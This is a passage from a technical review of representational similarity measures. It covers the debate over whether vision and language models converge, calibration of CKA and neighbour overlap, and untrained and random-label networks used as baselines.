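Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original comparison with the same number of image–caption pairs. They paired each of 12 language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with each of 17 vision models from five families, for a total of 204 model pairs. For each score, they computed the correlation between the language models' capability ranking and the highest score over all layers, before and after calibration.

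| Score | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 model pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry came from the width and depth of the models, whereas the convergence of neighbourhoods is real. They propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an Aristotelian one, named after Plato's student, which holds that networks converge to shared local neighbourhood relationships. This is a weaker claim, because two models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but the reverse is not true.

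The two hypotheses agree that vision and language models are related. All 204 pairs had a p-value below 0.05 for both CKA and neighbour overlap, and most reached about 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 shuffles. The dispute is over whether the relation gets stronger as language models improve. Calibration weakened the correlation for this trend from 0.86 to 0.45, but it is still positive, and the 204 pairs contain only 12 different language models. The main evidence for the Platonic hypothesis was neighbour overlap rather than this trend.

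Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the models agree on how close neighbours are, as well as on which inputs are neighbours. They used a version of CKA that gives weight only to inputs that are very close together. Its raw scores were near 1 but fell to about zero after calibration. This is weak evidence that the models disagree, because with such a narrow range each input counts as similar to little besides itself. Almost any two representations therefore score near 1, and a real relation between them can hardly raise the score.

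### How calibration can reverse a trend

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that the calibration could have removed the CKA trend. After a shuffle, the highest score tends to come from the pair of layers with the highest chance level, so the threshold lies close to that level. The highest real score may come from a different pair.

Suppose the threshold is the highest chance level among a language model's layer pairs with a vision model. A small language model has a highest CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, so its calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or about 0.33. A larger language model has a highest CKA of 0.45, but one of its layers has such a high participation ratio that the threshold rises to 0.30. Its calibrated score is (0.45 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.21. The larger model now ranks below the smaller one, even if the layer with the high participation ratio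 is not in the pair that scored 0.45.

Shi and colleagues prove that calibration reverses the order of two models when the highest chance level grows sufficiently faster than the highest score. Neighbour overlap and debiased CKA each have a chance level that is the same at every layer, so calibrating them can only change the order of models whose highest scores are nearly equal.

They tested the argument on four families of language models, using the same 1,024 image–caption pairs and 17 vision models. For each vision model, they computed the rank correlation between the language models' sizes and their highest CKA with that model over all layers, then averaged the 17 correlations.

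| Family | Parameters | CKA trend before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score, and the trend disappeared, reversed or became much weaker. In Pythia, the raw score rose by 0.024 and the threshold by 0.0063 each time the number of parameters doubled, so the trend remained. Calibration changed the trends of neighbour overlap and debiased CKA by 0.06 or less in every family.

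The most convincing part of the reply is that Shi and colleagues could forecast the chance thresholds without comparing any models. A participation ratio requires the activations of only one network, so they calculated the thresholds for LLaMA-1, OpenLLaMA and Pythia before computing scores for the new models in these families. They then combined these thresholds with the measured raw scores to predict which of two model sizes would rank higher after calibration. This gave a definite prediction in 30 of 34 comparisons involving the largest OpenLLaMA model and in 352 of 357 comparisons within Pythia, and all of these predictions were correct. However, one preregistered prediction failed, because calibration lowered the Pythia trend by only 0.04 rather than the expected 0.10 or more.

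The reversal on LLaMA-1 is weaker evidence than it appears because the test includes only three sizes of the model. Three sizes have six possible orders, so no trend across them can have an exact p-value below 1/6. OpenLLaMA has the same limitation. Size, depth and width also increase together within these families, which makes their effects hard to separate.

If the reversal came only from judging one pair of layers by the chance level of another, calibrating each pair separately before taking the maximum should prevent it. Shi and colleagues predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would stay positive under this procedure, but it fell to −0.88. The chance level may therefore also grow with model size at the layers that score highest, in which case some of the raw trend on LLaMA-1 was inflation, as Gröger and colleagues had argued.

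### Fixed layers and preprocessing

A researcher can avoid the search by choosing the layers in advance. Shi and colleagues did this for both the middle layers and the last layers. When they prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues did, the CKA trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question.

This result depends on how the activations are prepared. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations and scaled each row to unit length. With this preparation, and with the average shuffled score subtracted, the trend for the middle layers of BLOOMZ was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. Neighbour overlap was affected as badly as CKA, even though calibration had barely changed its trend. Choosing layers in advance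 therefore doesn't settle the question by itself.

The two papers also disagree about debiased CKA. Gröger and colleagues report that calibration reduced its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01, while Shi and colleagues found changes of at most 0.06. Gröger and colleagues compute one correlation across all model pairs and rank the language models by capability, whereas Shi and colleagues work within each family and rank them by size. But these differences hardly explain why calibration would matter so much in one study and so little in the other. The threshold for debiased CKA should normally be very low, even after a search over thousands of layer pairs, so subtracting it should barely affect any correlation. The drop to −0.01 needs an explanation before it can count as evidence against convergence. If the 0.65 holds up, it supports the Platonic side, because debiased CKA has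 no positive chance level that could produce a trend.

### Neighbour overlap on larger test sets

The neighbour-overlap trend survived calibration, but Koepke and colleagues question what it measures. With 1,024 images, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of the collection. A picture of a car may have other vehicles as its neighbours because nothing closer is available. Captions about vehicles may be close to each other for the same reason, so the two models' neighbours overlap because they share a broad category. In a much larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car, so the neighbours would differ even though both are sensible.

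To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger collections. They used DINOv2 as the vision model and OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters as the language model. With k = 10, the overlap fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million pairs. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

Chance cannot explain this decline. Among 15 million candidates, the chance level for k = 10 is less than one in a million, so an overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level. Koepke and colleagues reply that an overlap far above chance is not the same as convergence, because two identical representations would agree on every neighbour however large the collection.

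The most important control compares models that process the same kind of data. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest neighbour 59% to 62% of the time in every collection up to one million pairs, and two sizes of DINOv2 agreed 35% to 45% of the time. Overlap between models of the same kind fell by at most half, while overlap between vision and language models fell about fiftyfold.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the choice of layers could explain the collapse. They searched again for the best layers at each collection size and subtracted the expected overlap under shuffled pairings, but the decline remained. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words raised the overlap, but it still fell.

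When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the collection as it grew, the overlap stayed stable. Among one million pairs, the link between overlap and language-model capability disappeared with k = 10 and returned when k was 1% of the collection. They therefore argue that the "local" agreement in the Aristotelian hypothesis is really agreement on broad categories.

### A finer scale

Shi and colleagues reply that enlarging the test set while keeping k fixed changes what the score measures. In a denser set, each input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the score compares the models over shorter distances. Two models can agree on which inputs belong to the nearest 1% and disagree on the nearest 0.001%.

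Their own measurements used between 256 and 16,384 images from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. With k = 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on the smallest test set to 0.0085 on the largest, a drop of about a third with each doubling. Each doubling reduced the overlap by about 14% for pairs of vision models and by less than 1% for language models that differed only in their random starting point. The chance level halves with each doubling. As in the larger study, the overlap was nearly stable when k was a fixed share of the test set. At the same share, results for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by no more than 4%, although results for k = 1 differed by up to 19%.

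Shi and colleagues claim only that the change of scale explains at least part of the collapse. They had planned to test whether their theory could predict the overlap on new data, but none of their methods for estimating the necessary quantities passed a preliminary check, so they did not run the test.

The reply does little to weaken the conclusion of Koepke and colleagues, who already describe a fixed k as a test that becomes finer as the test set grows. Moving to a finer scale lowers the overlap only if the models' nearest neighbours differ at that scale. Models of the same kind kept most of their overlap under the same change. The reply does establish that neighbour overlap from test sets of different sizes cannot be compared at a fixed k. Researchers should report k as a share of the test set and, ideally, give results for several shares.

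### Do better language models still align more?

Koepke and colleagues also checked the original prediction against newer models, evaluating 55 language models on the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs with k = 10. When they measured capability by tests of knowledge and reasoning, the newer models' overlap with vision models levelled off instead of following the upward line fitted to the older models. The line predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than their average did. The trend partly continued when capability was measured by two older benchmarks, which are closer to plain text prediction. All of these comparisons used DINOv2 vision models, so they don't show what would happen if vision models improved as well.

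A further experiment by Koepke and colleagues helps explain why different scores support different conclusions. They used photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. Measured by CKA, the agreement between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of the agreement between different vision models, but it was only 51% to 58% when measured by RSA, computed as a rank correlation over all distances. The three strongest directions of variation carried about 80% of the weight in CKA. When the researchers kept only those three, the RSA score between vision and language models was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the remaining directions. Even a real upward trend in CKA could therefore mean that models increasingly agree on a few broad distinctions, which is a much weaker claim than the Platonic hypothesis.

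The captions also limit the measured agreement. On the original 1,024 images, CKA between vision and language models rose from 0.66 to 0.82 as generated captions became longer, and most of the increase had occurred by about 250 words. The short Wikipedia captions used in the reanalysis omit much of what the images contain, and calibration cannot restore the missing information.

### Detecting a relation and ranking its strength

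Calibrating the maximum remains a valid way to test whether any layer of one model is related to any layer of another. If the inputs are exchangeable, it keeps the false-positive rate within its limit however many layers the researcher searches. The reply by Shi and colleagues does not change this, so the finding that all 204 pairs of vision and language models are related still holds.

Ranking models by their calibrated maximum can be misleading with ordinary CKA, because the result can combine the similarity of one pair of layers with the chance level of another. A larger model can then rank lower because of a layer that isn't in its best-matching pair. The loss of the CKA trend after calibration is therefore poor evidence against the Platonic hypothesis. Chance levels also rise with width, so the raw trend isn't good evidence for the hypothesis either. Neighbour overlap and debiased CKA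 are safer for comparing models of different sizes. Researchers should also choose the preprocessing in advance and check whether the trend survives reasonable alternatives.

Calibration barely affects the disagreement about scale. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, it removes roughly 0.01 from a neighbour overlap of 0.135, and with millions of inputs it removes almost nothing. A full pairing shuffle matches pictures of cars with captions about birds and buildings, so two models can pass the test by agreeing only on broad categories. Testing for finer agreement requires a null model that preserves the categories, such as a shuffle that swaps captions only among pictures of cars.

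## Untrained networks as the baseline

Two networks with random weights can pass a pairing-shuffle test, so passing it does not show that training made two trained networks alike. To test whether training did, researchers replace both networks' trained weights with random ones, which removes everything the networks learned but keeps the architecture and the inputs.

Architecture and inputs alone can produce a high CKA score. Nearly any network will respond in nearly the same way to two photographs that match almost pixel for pixel, and the early layers of most networks will respond differently to photographs that differ strongly. Two networks will therefore place largely the same photographs close together, which makes their CKA high.

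To turn this into a test, a researcher draws fresh random weights for both networks, records the score and repeats this many times. If training made no difference, the score of the trained pair would be one more draw from the same distribution, so the p-value formula for shuffles also applies. With 50 independent untrained pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02.

### When random networks score higher than trained ones

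*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared two pairs of ResNet-18 image classifiers on 20 photographs from CIFAR-10. The first pair was a network pretrained on ImageNet and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which should have similar early layers. The second pair was two copies of the pretrained network, each with different random noise added to every weight. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, much larger than a typical weight, so it swamped what the network had learned.

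In the first layer, raw CKA was higher between the two randomised networks (0.99) than between the pretrained network and its fine-tuned version (0.95).

Cui and colleagues blame the photographs. The similarities between the raw images carry over into both networks and push the score up, so they remove them before comparing the networks. With linear CKA, the correction goes as follows:

1. Build the Gram matrix K₀ of the inputs from their raw pixels, and the Gram matrix K of the layer from its activations.
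2. Find the multiple of K₀ that comes closest to K. This is ordinary regression with the entries of the two matrices as data, and the multiplier is α = ⟨K₀, K⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩.
3. Subtract it, which leaves the remainder K − αK₀.
4. Remove any directions in which the remainder has negative variance. They appear when the regression subtracts more of an input direction than the layer contains, and CKA needs matrices without them.
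5. Do the same for the other network, with its own α, and compute CKA between the two remainders.

We can extend the four-input example from the beginning to show the effect. Each input is now a single pixel, with values x = (1, 1, −1, −1) across the four inputs. Let y = (1, −1, 1, −1) and z = (1, −1, −1, 1) be two other patterns, uncorrelated with x and with each other. One random network has two units with responses 3x and y, and another has two with responses 3x and z. Their CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99, because the pixel dominates both. The regression gives α = 9 for each network. Subtracting 9xxᵀ leaves yyᵀ in one and zzᵀ in the other, so the corrected score is 0.

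In a second pair, both trained networks have learned to pick out y. One has responses x and 2y, and the other has responses 2x and 2y. Their CKA is only 0.86, but their remainders are identical, so their corrected score is 1. The correction therefore reverses which pair scores as more similar.

It did the same for the real networks. The score fell from 0.99 to 0.43 for the randomised pair, and from 0.95 to 0.72 for the pretrained and fine-tuned pair. Cui and colleagues call the result deconfounded CKA. It differs from debiased CKA, which removes each input's match with itself but leaves the similarities between inputs in place.

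A score of 0.43 for two random networks is far from zero. One likely reason is the small number of photographs. Deconfounded CKA applies ordinary CKA to the remainders, so it has the same positive chance level. With 20 inputs and a participation ratio of 8 in both remainders, a pairing shuffle would give 8/19 on average, or about 0.42. The score may also be high because the correction removes only what is proportional to the pixel similarities. Two random networks of the same design also filter and pool the image in the same way, and some of that common processing may remain after the correction. However, Cui and colleagues found that adding squares and higher powers of the pixel similarities hardly improved the regression, especially in the early layers.

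### Telling trained pairs from random pairs

Cui and colleagues ran a larger experiment to test whether the correction helps to tell trained networks from random ones. They trained 50 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. Using the CIFAR-10 test images, they compared each one with the network pretrained on ImageNet at each of the eight blocks of layers. They counted a trained pair as detected if its score exceeded the upper end of the 95% interval of scores between random networks.

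The random networks were made either by adding very strong noise to the pretrained weights or by shuffling the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The table gives the share of the 50 trained pairs detected, first against the noise networks and then against the shuffled ones.

| Block | CKA | Deconfounded CKA | RSA | Deconfounded RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
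| 1 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.18 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.94 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.08 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.04 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.02 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Average of all eight | 0.24 / 0.41 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.02 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.26 |

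The correction raised CKA's average detection rate from 0.24 to 0.50 against the noise networks, but only from 0.41 to 0.51 against the scrambled networks. Scrambling is the closer control because it changes the positions of the weights but not their sizes.

Nearly all the entries are 0 or 1, but they are weaker evidence than 50 independent tests would give. All 50 trained pairs include the same ImageNet network, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

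These block-by-block figures come from the preprint. In the version published at NeurIPS, Cui and colleagues give the same averages for the noise networks and a detection rate of zero for every score in the last four blocks, but they describe the networks differently. The preprint describes adding noise to pretrained weights and comparing all 1,225 pairs among 50 networks, while the published paper describes drawing new random weights and comparing 50 pairs. The figures for the first-layer example are the same in both versions.

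### The deep blocks

Cui and colleagues report in their preprint that, in the last three blocks, the trained pairs scored much lower than the random pairs on all four measures. They suggest this is because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes of objects, so networks trained on them end up with different high-level representations.

If that is right, the failure may come from the experiment's assumption that the trained pairs are similar, rather than from the scores it tests. In the deep blocks, that assumption may be false. The result also shows that trained networks can score lower than random ones. Two random networks can agree in their deep layers because neither has learned to rearrange the images, while two trained networks can agree less because each has rearranged the images to suit different classes. A test that only checks for scores above the null distribution will miss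 this, although a score far below it is good evidence that training changed the representations.

Cui and colleagues also tried subtracting the previous layer's similarities instead of pixel similarities. Against scrambled networks, this raised the detection rate in block 5 from 0.04 to 0.78. Against noise networks, the detection rate stayed at zero in block 5 and fell from 1.00 to 0.42 in block 4. They do not recommend this version because it discards whatever the network computed in earlier layers.

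### When removing input similarity helps

Cui and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer, using six copies of the pretrained network, each with more noise in its weights than the last. Copies with less noise should score closer to the original, whatever the images. Across 19 kinds of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, CKA put neighbouring copies in the right order with a clear margin 18% of the time, and deconfounded CKA did so 29% of the time. On images from the ordinary test set, the rates were 65% and 80%.

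The correction made the largest difference when every comparison used different inputs. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian and compared each version with the original on sentences in its own language. English was the largest language in the original training text, and Russian differs strongly from it, so they expected fine-tuning on Russian to change the model more than fine-tuning on English. Raw CKA slightly reversed the expected ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.23 with the similarity of the languages in the published paper, and the correction raised this to 0.72. The preprint reported more extreme values, −0.36 and 0.92, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, and the experiment included only four languages. In a test of whether similar networks have similar accuracy on corrupted images, the correction raised the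 rank correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

Cui and colleagues expect CKA and its deconfounded version to support similar conclusions when all the networks process the same dataset. They also warn against the correction in some neuroscience studies, where the similarity of the inputs can be part of what the researcher wants to compare. For example, if two systems both preserve colour because it is useful to them, subtracting the pixel similarities removes a real similarity between the systems.

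### Comparing a trained network with an untrained one

Some researchers call a comparison between one trained and one untrained network a "random-network control". In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) ran this control on three image classifiers, using 2,048 inputs to compute debiased CKA between the last hidden layer of each trained network and the same layer of an untrained copy. The scores were 0.010 for ResNet-152, 0.058 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for GoogLeNet.

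These values are tiny but larger than chance would produce. With 2,048 inputs, debiased CKA after a pairing shuffle has a standard deviation of about 0.0007, so even 0.010 is about 14 standard deviations above zero. A little of what an untrained network does with an image is still recognisable after training. Armenta gives only single values, so how much they would vary with other random weights is unknown.

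Armenta credits the control to Cui and colleagues, but they compared untrained networks with each other rather than with trained ones. A score between two untrained networks measures how similar architecture and inputs alone make them, whereas a score between a trained and an untrained network measures how much of the untrained representation survives training.

The two scores can be completely different. Suppose that every untrained network responds only to pattern x from the earlier example, and every trained network responds only to y. Two untrained networks then have a CKA of 1, as do two trained networks, but a trained and an untrained network have a CKA of 0. Training has replaced one shared representation with another without making the networks more similar to each other, but anyone who used the 0 as the baseline would conclude that training created all of the similarity between trained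 networks.

Armenta's numbers could be misread in the same way. In his study, different trained architectures had a debiased CKA of 0.36 to 0.54 with each other, far above 0.01 to 0.06. We can't attribute the difference to training without also knowing the scores between untrained networks of these architectures.

### What untrained networks have in common

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, made both comparisons with the same method on 162 vision models. They recorded each model's last hidden layer on 22,248 photographs of objects, then broke down the model's table of similarities between photographs into 50 dimensions. Every photograph has a score of zero or more on each dimension. For example, photographs of animals might score high on one dimension and photographs of red things on another.

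To measure how widely models share a dimension, they matched the dimensions of every two models one to one and computed the squared cosine between matched dimensions. They calibrated the result with a pairing shuffle, as with the calibrated score described earlier. A dimension's universality is its average calibrated value over all other models. It is 1 if every model has the same dimension and near 0 if the agreement is no better than chance.

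They repeated the analysis on untrained versions of all 79 architectures in the collection, as well as on raw pixels and random noise.

| Comparison | Average universality |
|---|---|
| Trained models with each other | 0.196 |
| Untrained models with each other | 0.223 |
| Untrained models with trained models | 0.047 |
| Raw pixels with trained models | 0.031 |
| Random noise with trained models | 0.030 |

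Untrained networks shared dimensions with each other far above chance, and at least as much as trained networks did with each other, but they shared almost none with the trained networks. This is close to the extreme case above, in which training replaces one shared representation with another.

The trained models differ in training data and objectives as well as in architecture, while the untrained models differ only in architecture and random weights. The differences in data and objectives can lower the trained models' agreement, so the gap between 0.223 and 0.196 does not mean that training makes networks less alike.

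Raw pixels scored no higher than noise against the trained models, so pixel similarity cannot explain what trained models share in their last hidden layer. This fits Cui and colleagues' finding that removing pixel similarity helps mainly in early layers. The table does not compare pixels with untrained models, so it does not show whether the dimensions that untrained models share come from the pixels or from processing common to their architectures.

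Mahner and colleagues then asked whether the shared dimensions matter for biological vision. Among trained models, those with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, with a correlation of 0.74. Among untrained models, the correlation was 0.06. Untrained models also predicted human judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out barely above chance, at 35.2% against 33.3%, but those that shared more dimensions with other untrained models predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.67. Some of the structure that architecture and images produce without training may therefore be relevant to how people see objects.

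### When untrained networks seem to match the brain better

Several studies have reported that untrained networks match or beat trained ones as models of the primary visual cortex (V1). If so, early vision might depend more on its wiring than on learning. Leutenegger re-examined one of his own results of this kind in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (2026) and traced it to a choice in data processing.

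His original analysis used RSA with correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between the response patterns to two images. The data came from three people who viewed 720 images in a brain scanner. An untrained network scored 0.030 higher than the same network after training on CIFAR-10.

Some voxels respond more strongly than others to every image, which can hide differences between the images' effects. Suppose that three voxels have average responses of 8, 2 and 5. One image changes them to 9, 1 and 5, and another changes them to 7, 3 and 5. The correlation between these two patterns is 1, so the images look identical. Subtracting each voxel's average leaves (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), which have a correlation of −1 because the two images had opposite effects.

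When the average pattern stays in the data, the distances between images depend mainly on how strongly each image drives that pattern. In the visual cortex, this strength depends on the image's contrast. The similarities in the untrained network depended even more on overall response strength than those in the trained network did, which gave the untrained network its advantage.

Leutenegger confirmed the explanation by removing and restoring the average pattern. Removing it shrank the untrained network's advantage from 0.030 to 0.005, while using completely unnormalised responses increased the advantage to 0.100. He then predicted that the advantage would also appear in a second dataset, with eight people, if he left the responses unnormalised. The advantage there was 0.116, and it appeared in all eight people. With the standard normalisation for that dataset, none of 28 ways of running the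 analysis favoured the untrained network. Removing the effect of response strength from the unnormalised data turned the 0.116 advantage into a disadvantage of 0.009.

He also used ridge regression, which predicts each voxel's response to new images from the network's activations. The trained network did better than the untrained one in both datasets at every level of spatial detail he tried. But a simple model of brightness and contrast did better than any of the networks. Beating an untrained network is therefore a weak test for a model of this brain area, and simple image measurements can be a stricter baseline.

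Results also depend on how one builds the untrained network. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales each unit by averages collected during training. An untrained network has no such averages, so one can either leave the default values or collect averages by running images through it without changing any weights. In one person's data, these two versions differed by 0.047 under RSA, more than the untrained network's advantage over the trained one, but by only 0.002 under ridge regression.

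This evidence comes from a single author who did not make his analysis plan public beforehand, and 24 of the 88 predictions he made in advance failed. All the scores are also very low, so small biases can determine which network scores higher. Still, in two separate datasets, the untrained networks' advantage appeared or disappeared depending on one processing step, which is hard to explain if the advantage reflects a real property of those networks. Linear CKA avoids this particular problem because its definition includes subtracting each unit's average.

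### How early in training similarity appears

With an untrained baseline, researchers compare the start of training with the end. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) studied the period in between by following independently trained ImageNet networks through the first ten epochs (passes through the training data). At each stage, they aligned the activations of two networks with a Procrustes rotation and measured the resulting correlation.

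Nearly all of the eventual alignment appeared within the first epoch, well before the networks became accurate. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the alignment comes mainly from the image statistics, the architecture and early training, rather than from networks converging on the same solution to the task. This counts against the Platonic hypothesis, which links convergence to good performance.

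The alignment also weakened with depth. On 17 altered versions of the ImageNet photographs, early layers stayed about as aligned as on the originals, while later layers became less aligned. Alignment correlated with accuracy on the altered images only in the deeper layers. The conclusion that the task matters little is therefore more convincing for early layers than for late ones.

ImageNet has more than a million training images, so a network typically updates its weights thousands of times in the first epoch. The alignment that architecture and inputs produce by themselves therefore has to be measured before the first update. The results of Mahner and colleagues suggest that this starting alignment would not explain the final alignment, at least in the last hidden layer, where trained networks share almost no dimensions with untrained ones. What trained networks have in common would then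 have to come from learning, even if most of that learning happens early.

Neither result shows what the networks learn from in that first epoch. Each update uses both the images and their labels, and an untrained network has been trained on neither. Separating their effects requires a control trained on the same images without correct labels, such as a network trained on random labels.

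## Networks trained on shuffled labels

A researcher makes a random-label network by shuffling the labels of the training data and then training a network as usual. One photograph of a frog may now have the label "truck" and another the label "ship". A large enough network can still learn the assigned label of almost every training photograph, but only by memorising, because nothing in a photograph predicts its shuffled label. The resulting network has been trained on the same images as a normal network, with the same kind of optimisation, but has not learned the real task.

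To separate the effect of the images from that of the labels, researchers train several networks on the true labels and several on shuffled labels, each from different starting weights, and compute the similarity of every pair. If two true-label networks are usually much more alike than two shuffled-label networks, the architecture, images and training process cannot fully explain the similarity between the true-label networks.

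### Generalising and memorising networks

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained ten image classifiers of the same design on CIFAR-10, five with the true labels and five with the same set of shuffled labels. Both groups fitted their training labels almost perfectly. The ten networks formed ten true-label pairs, ten shuffled-label pairs and 25 mixed pairs.

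Morcos and colleagues measured similarity with projection-weighted CCA, a variant of CCA. Plain CCA weights every pair of matched directions equally. When they compared networks during training with their final versions, many of the correlations kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off, so they concluded that the directions involved were mostly noise. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's activations.

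In the early layers, pairs of true-label networks, pairs of random-label networks and mixed pairs were all equally similar. In the later layers, true-label networks were clearly more similar to each other than random-label networks were. Two random-label networks were no more alike than a mixed pair, even though they had memorised the same labels. On training images, the networks in each group gave nearly identical outputs, which is unavoidable when they all fit the same labels. On test images, only the true-label networks still agreed.

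Morcos and colleagues suggest that the early layers match because networks need features such as edge detectors whatever the labels are. However, they did not include untrained networks, so the architecture and the images alone might have produced the same similarity.

The result also depends on the score. Comparing activations directly, with cosine or Euclidean distance, did not reveal the difference between the groups. The problem that Kornblith and colleagues found with CCA in very wide layers is unlikely to matter here, because Morcos and colleagues averaged each filter's responses over the whole image. This left at most 512 columns, far fewer than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

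*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel et al., 2020) showed that the first-layer weights come to reflect the main directions of variation in the images, even though the labels carry no information. Networks first trained on random labels could then learn a new task faster than networks starting from scratch, although the later layers sometimes became so specialised that they hid this benefit. A random-label network is therefore a stricter baseline than an untrained one for claims about labels, because it keeps part of what training extracts from the images.

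### One shuffle or several

A researcher can give every random-label network the same shuffled labels or shuffle them separately for each network. On training images, this choice can determine the measured similarity. For example, suppose each network's last hidden layer has a single unit that outputs the label the network has learned for each of the four inputs from earlier. Two networks that have memorised the same shuffle, y = (1, −1, 1, −1), have a CKA of 1. If one has memorised y and the other z = (1, −1, −1, 1), their CKA is 0.

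The same reasoning applies to larger datasets. If a layer represents only which of C equally common classes an input belongs to, its participation ratio is C − 1. Shuffling the labels separately for each network then has the same effect as a pairing shuffle, so the average CKA is (C − 1)/(n − 1) for n training images, or about 0.0002 for ten classes and 50,000 images. If the networks are trained on the same shuffled labels, the CKA is 1. Real layers also retain information about the images themselves, so their scores will lie between these two values.

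Morcos and colleagues trained their random-label networks on the same shuffled labels and measured similarity on the training images. Both choices should have made these networks more alike, yet their later hidden layers were still less alike than those of true-label networks. The result is therefore more convincing than it would have been with separate shuffles. Held-out images are better for a new experiment, because no network has memorised a label for them.

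### The random-label test in the ReSi benchmark

Researchers have also used random-label networks to evaluate the similarity scores themselves. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) compared 24 scores on six tests, one of which uses networks trained with different shares of random labels. They trained five networks for each share and compared their last hidden layers on data held out from training. They reasoned that a good score should rate two networks trained with the same share as more similar than two trained with different shares.

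Groups of networks were trained with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% random labels, but only groups whose accuracy clearly differed were kept. These were 0%, 25% and 100% for networks that process graphs, 0%, 75% and 100% for the language model BERT, and 0%, 50% and 75% for image classifiers. The image test therefore contains no networks trained on fully random labels.

Each similarity score was graded by ranking all pairs of networks by similarity and computing the area under the precision-recall curve. The area is 1 if every same-group pair ranks above every mixed pair. With three groups of five networks, 30 of the 105 pairs are same-group pairs, so a random ranking would give an area of about 0.29.

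The table shows some of the results. Here the graph network GraphSAGE sorts photographs from the website Flickr into categories, BERT judges whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative, and ResNet-18 sorts photographs into 100 classes.

| Score | GraphSAGE | BERT | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard version) | 0.43 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
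| RSA | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Procrustes | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Difference between distance tables | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Difference in magnitude | 0.72 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Difference in concentricity | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

Ten of the 24 scores separated the ResNet-18 groups perfectly, but most did much worse on BERT. The choice of dataset mattered as much as the choice of score. CKA separated the groups perfectly for all three graph architectures tested, including GraphSAGE, on a large network of computer-science papers, but its results for the same architectures were only 0.42 or 0.43 on a smaller citation network.

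The last two rows of the table are measures that each describe a single network with one number. Magnitude is the length of a network's average activation vector, and concentricity is the average cosine between that vector and the activations for each input. Shuffling the inputs would not change either measure, so they cannot show whether two networks respond to the same inputs in related ways. Yet magnitude separated the ResNet-18 groups perfectly, and concentricity separated the BERT groups almost perfectly. Because the overall size or spread of activations can distinguish these groups, a high grade on this test does not show that a score detects shared structure.

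### Do the groups have to differ?

The test assumes that networks trained with the same share of random labels have more similar internal representations than networks trained with different shares. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of assumption needs clear justification. They checked that the groups differed in accuracy, but they point out that networks with identical behaviour can work differently internally.

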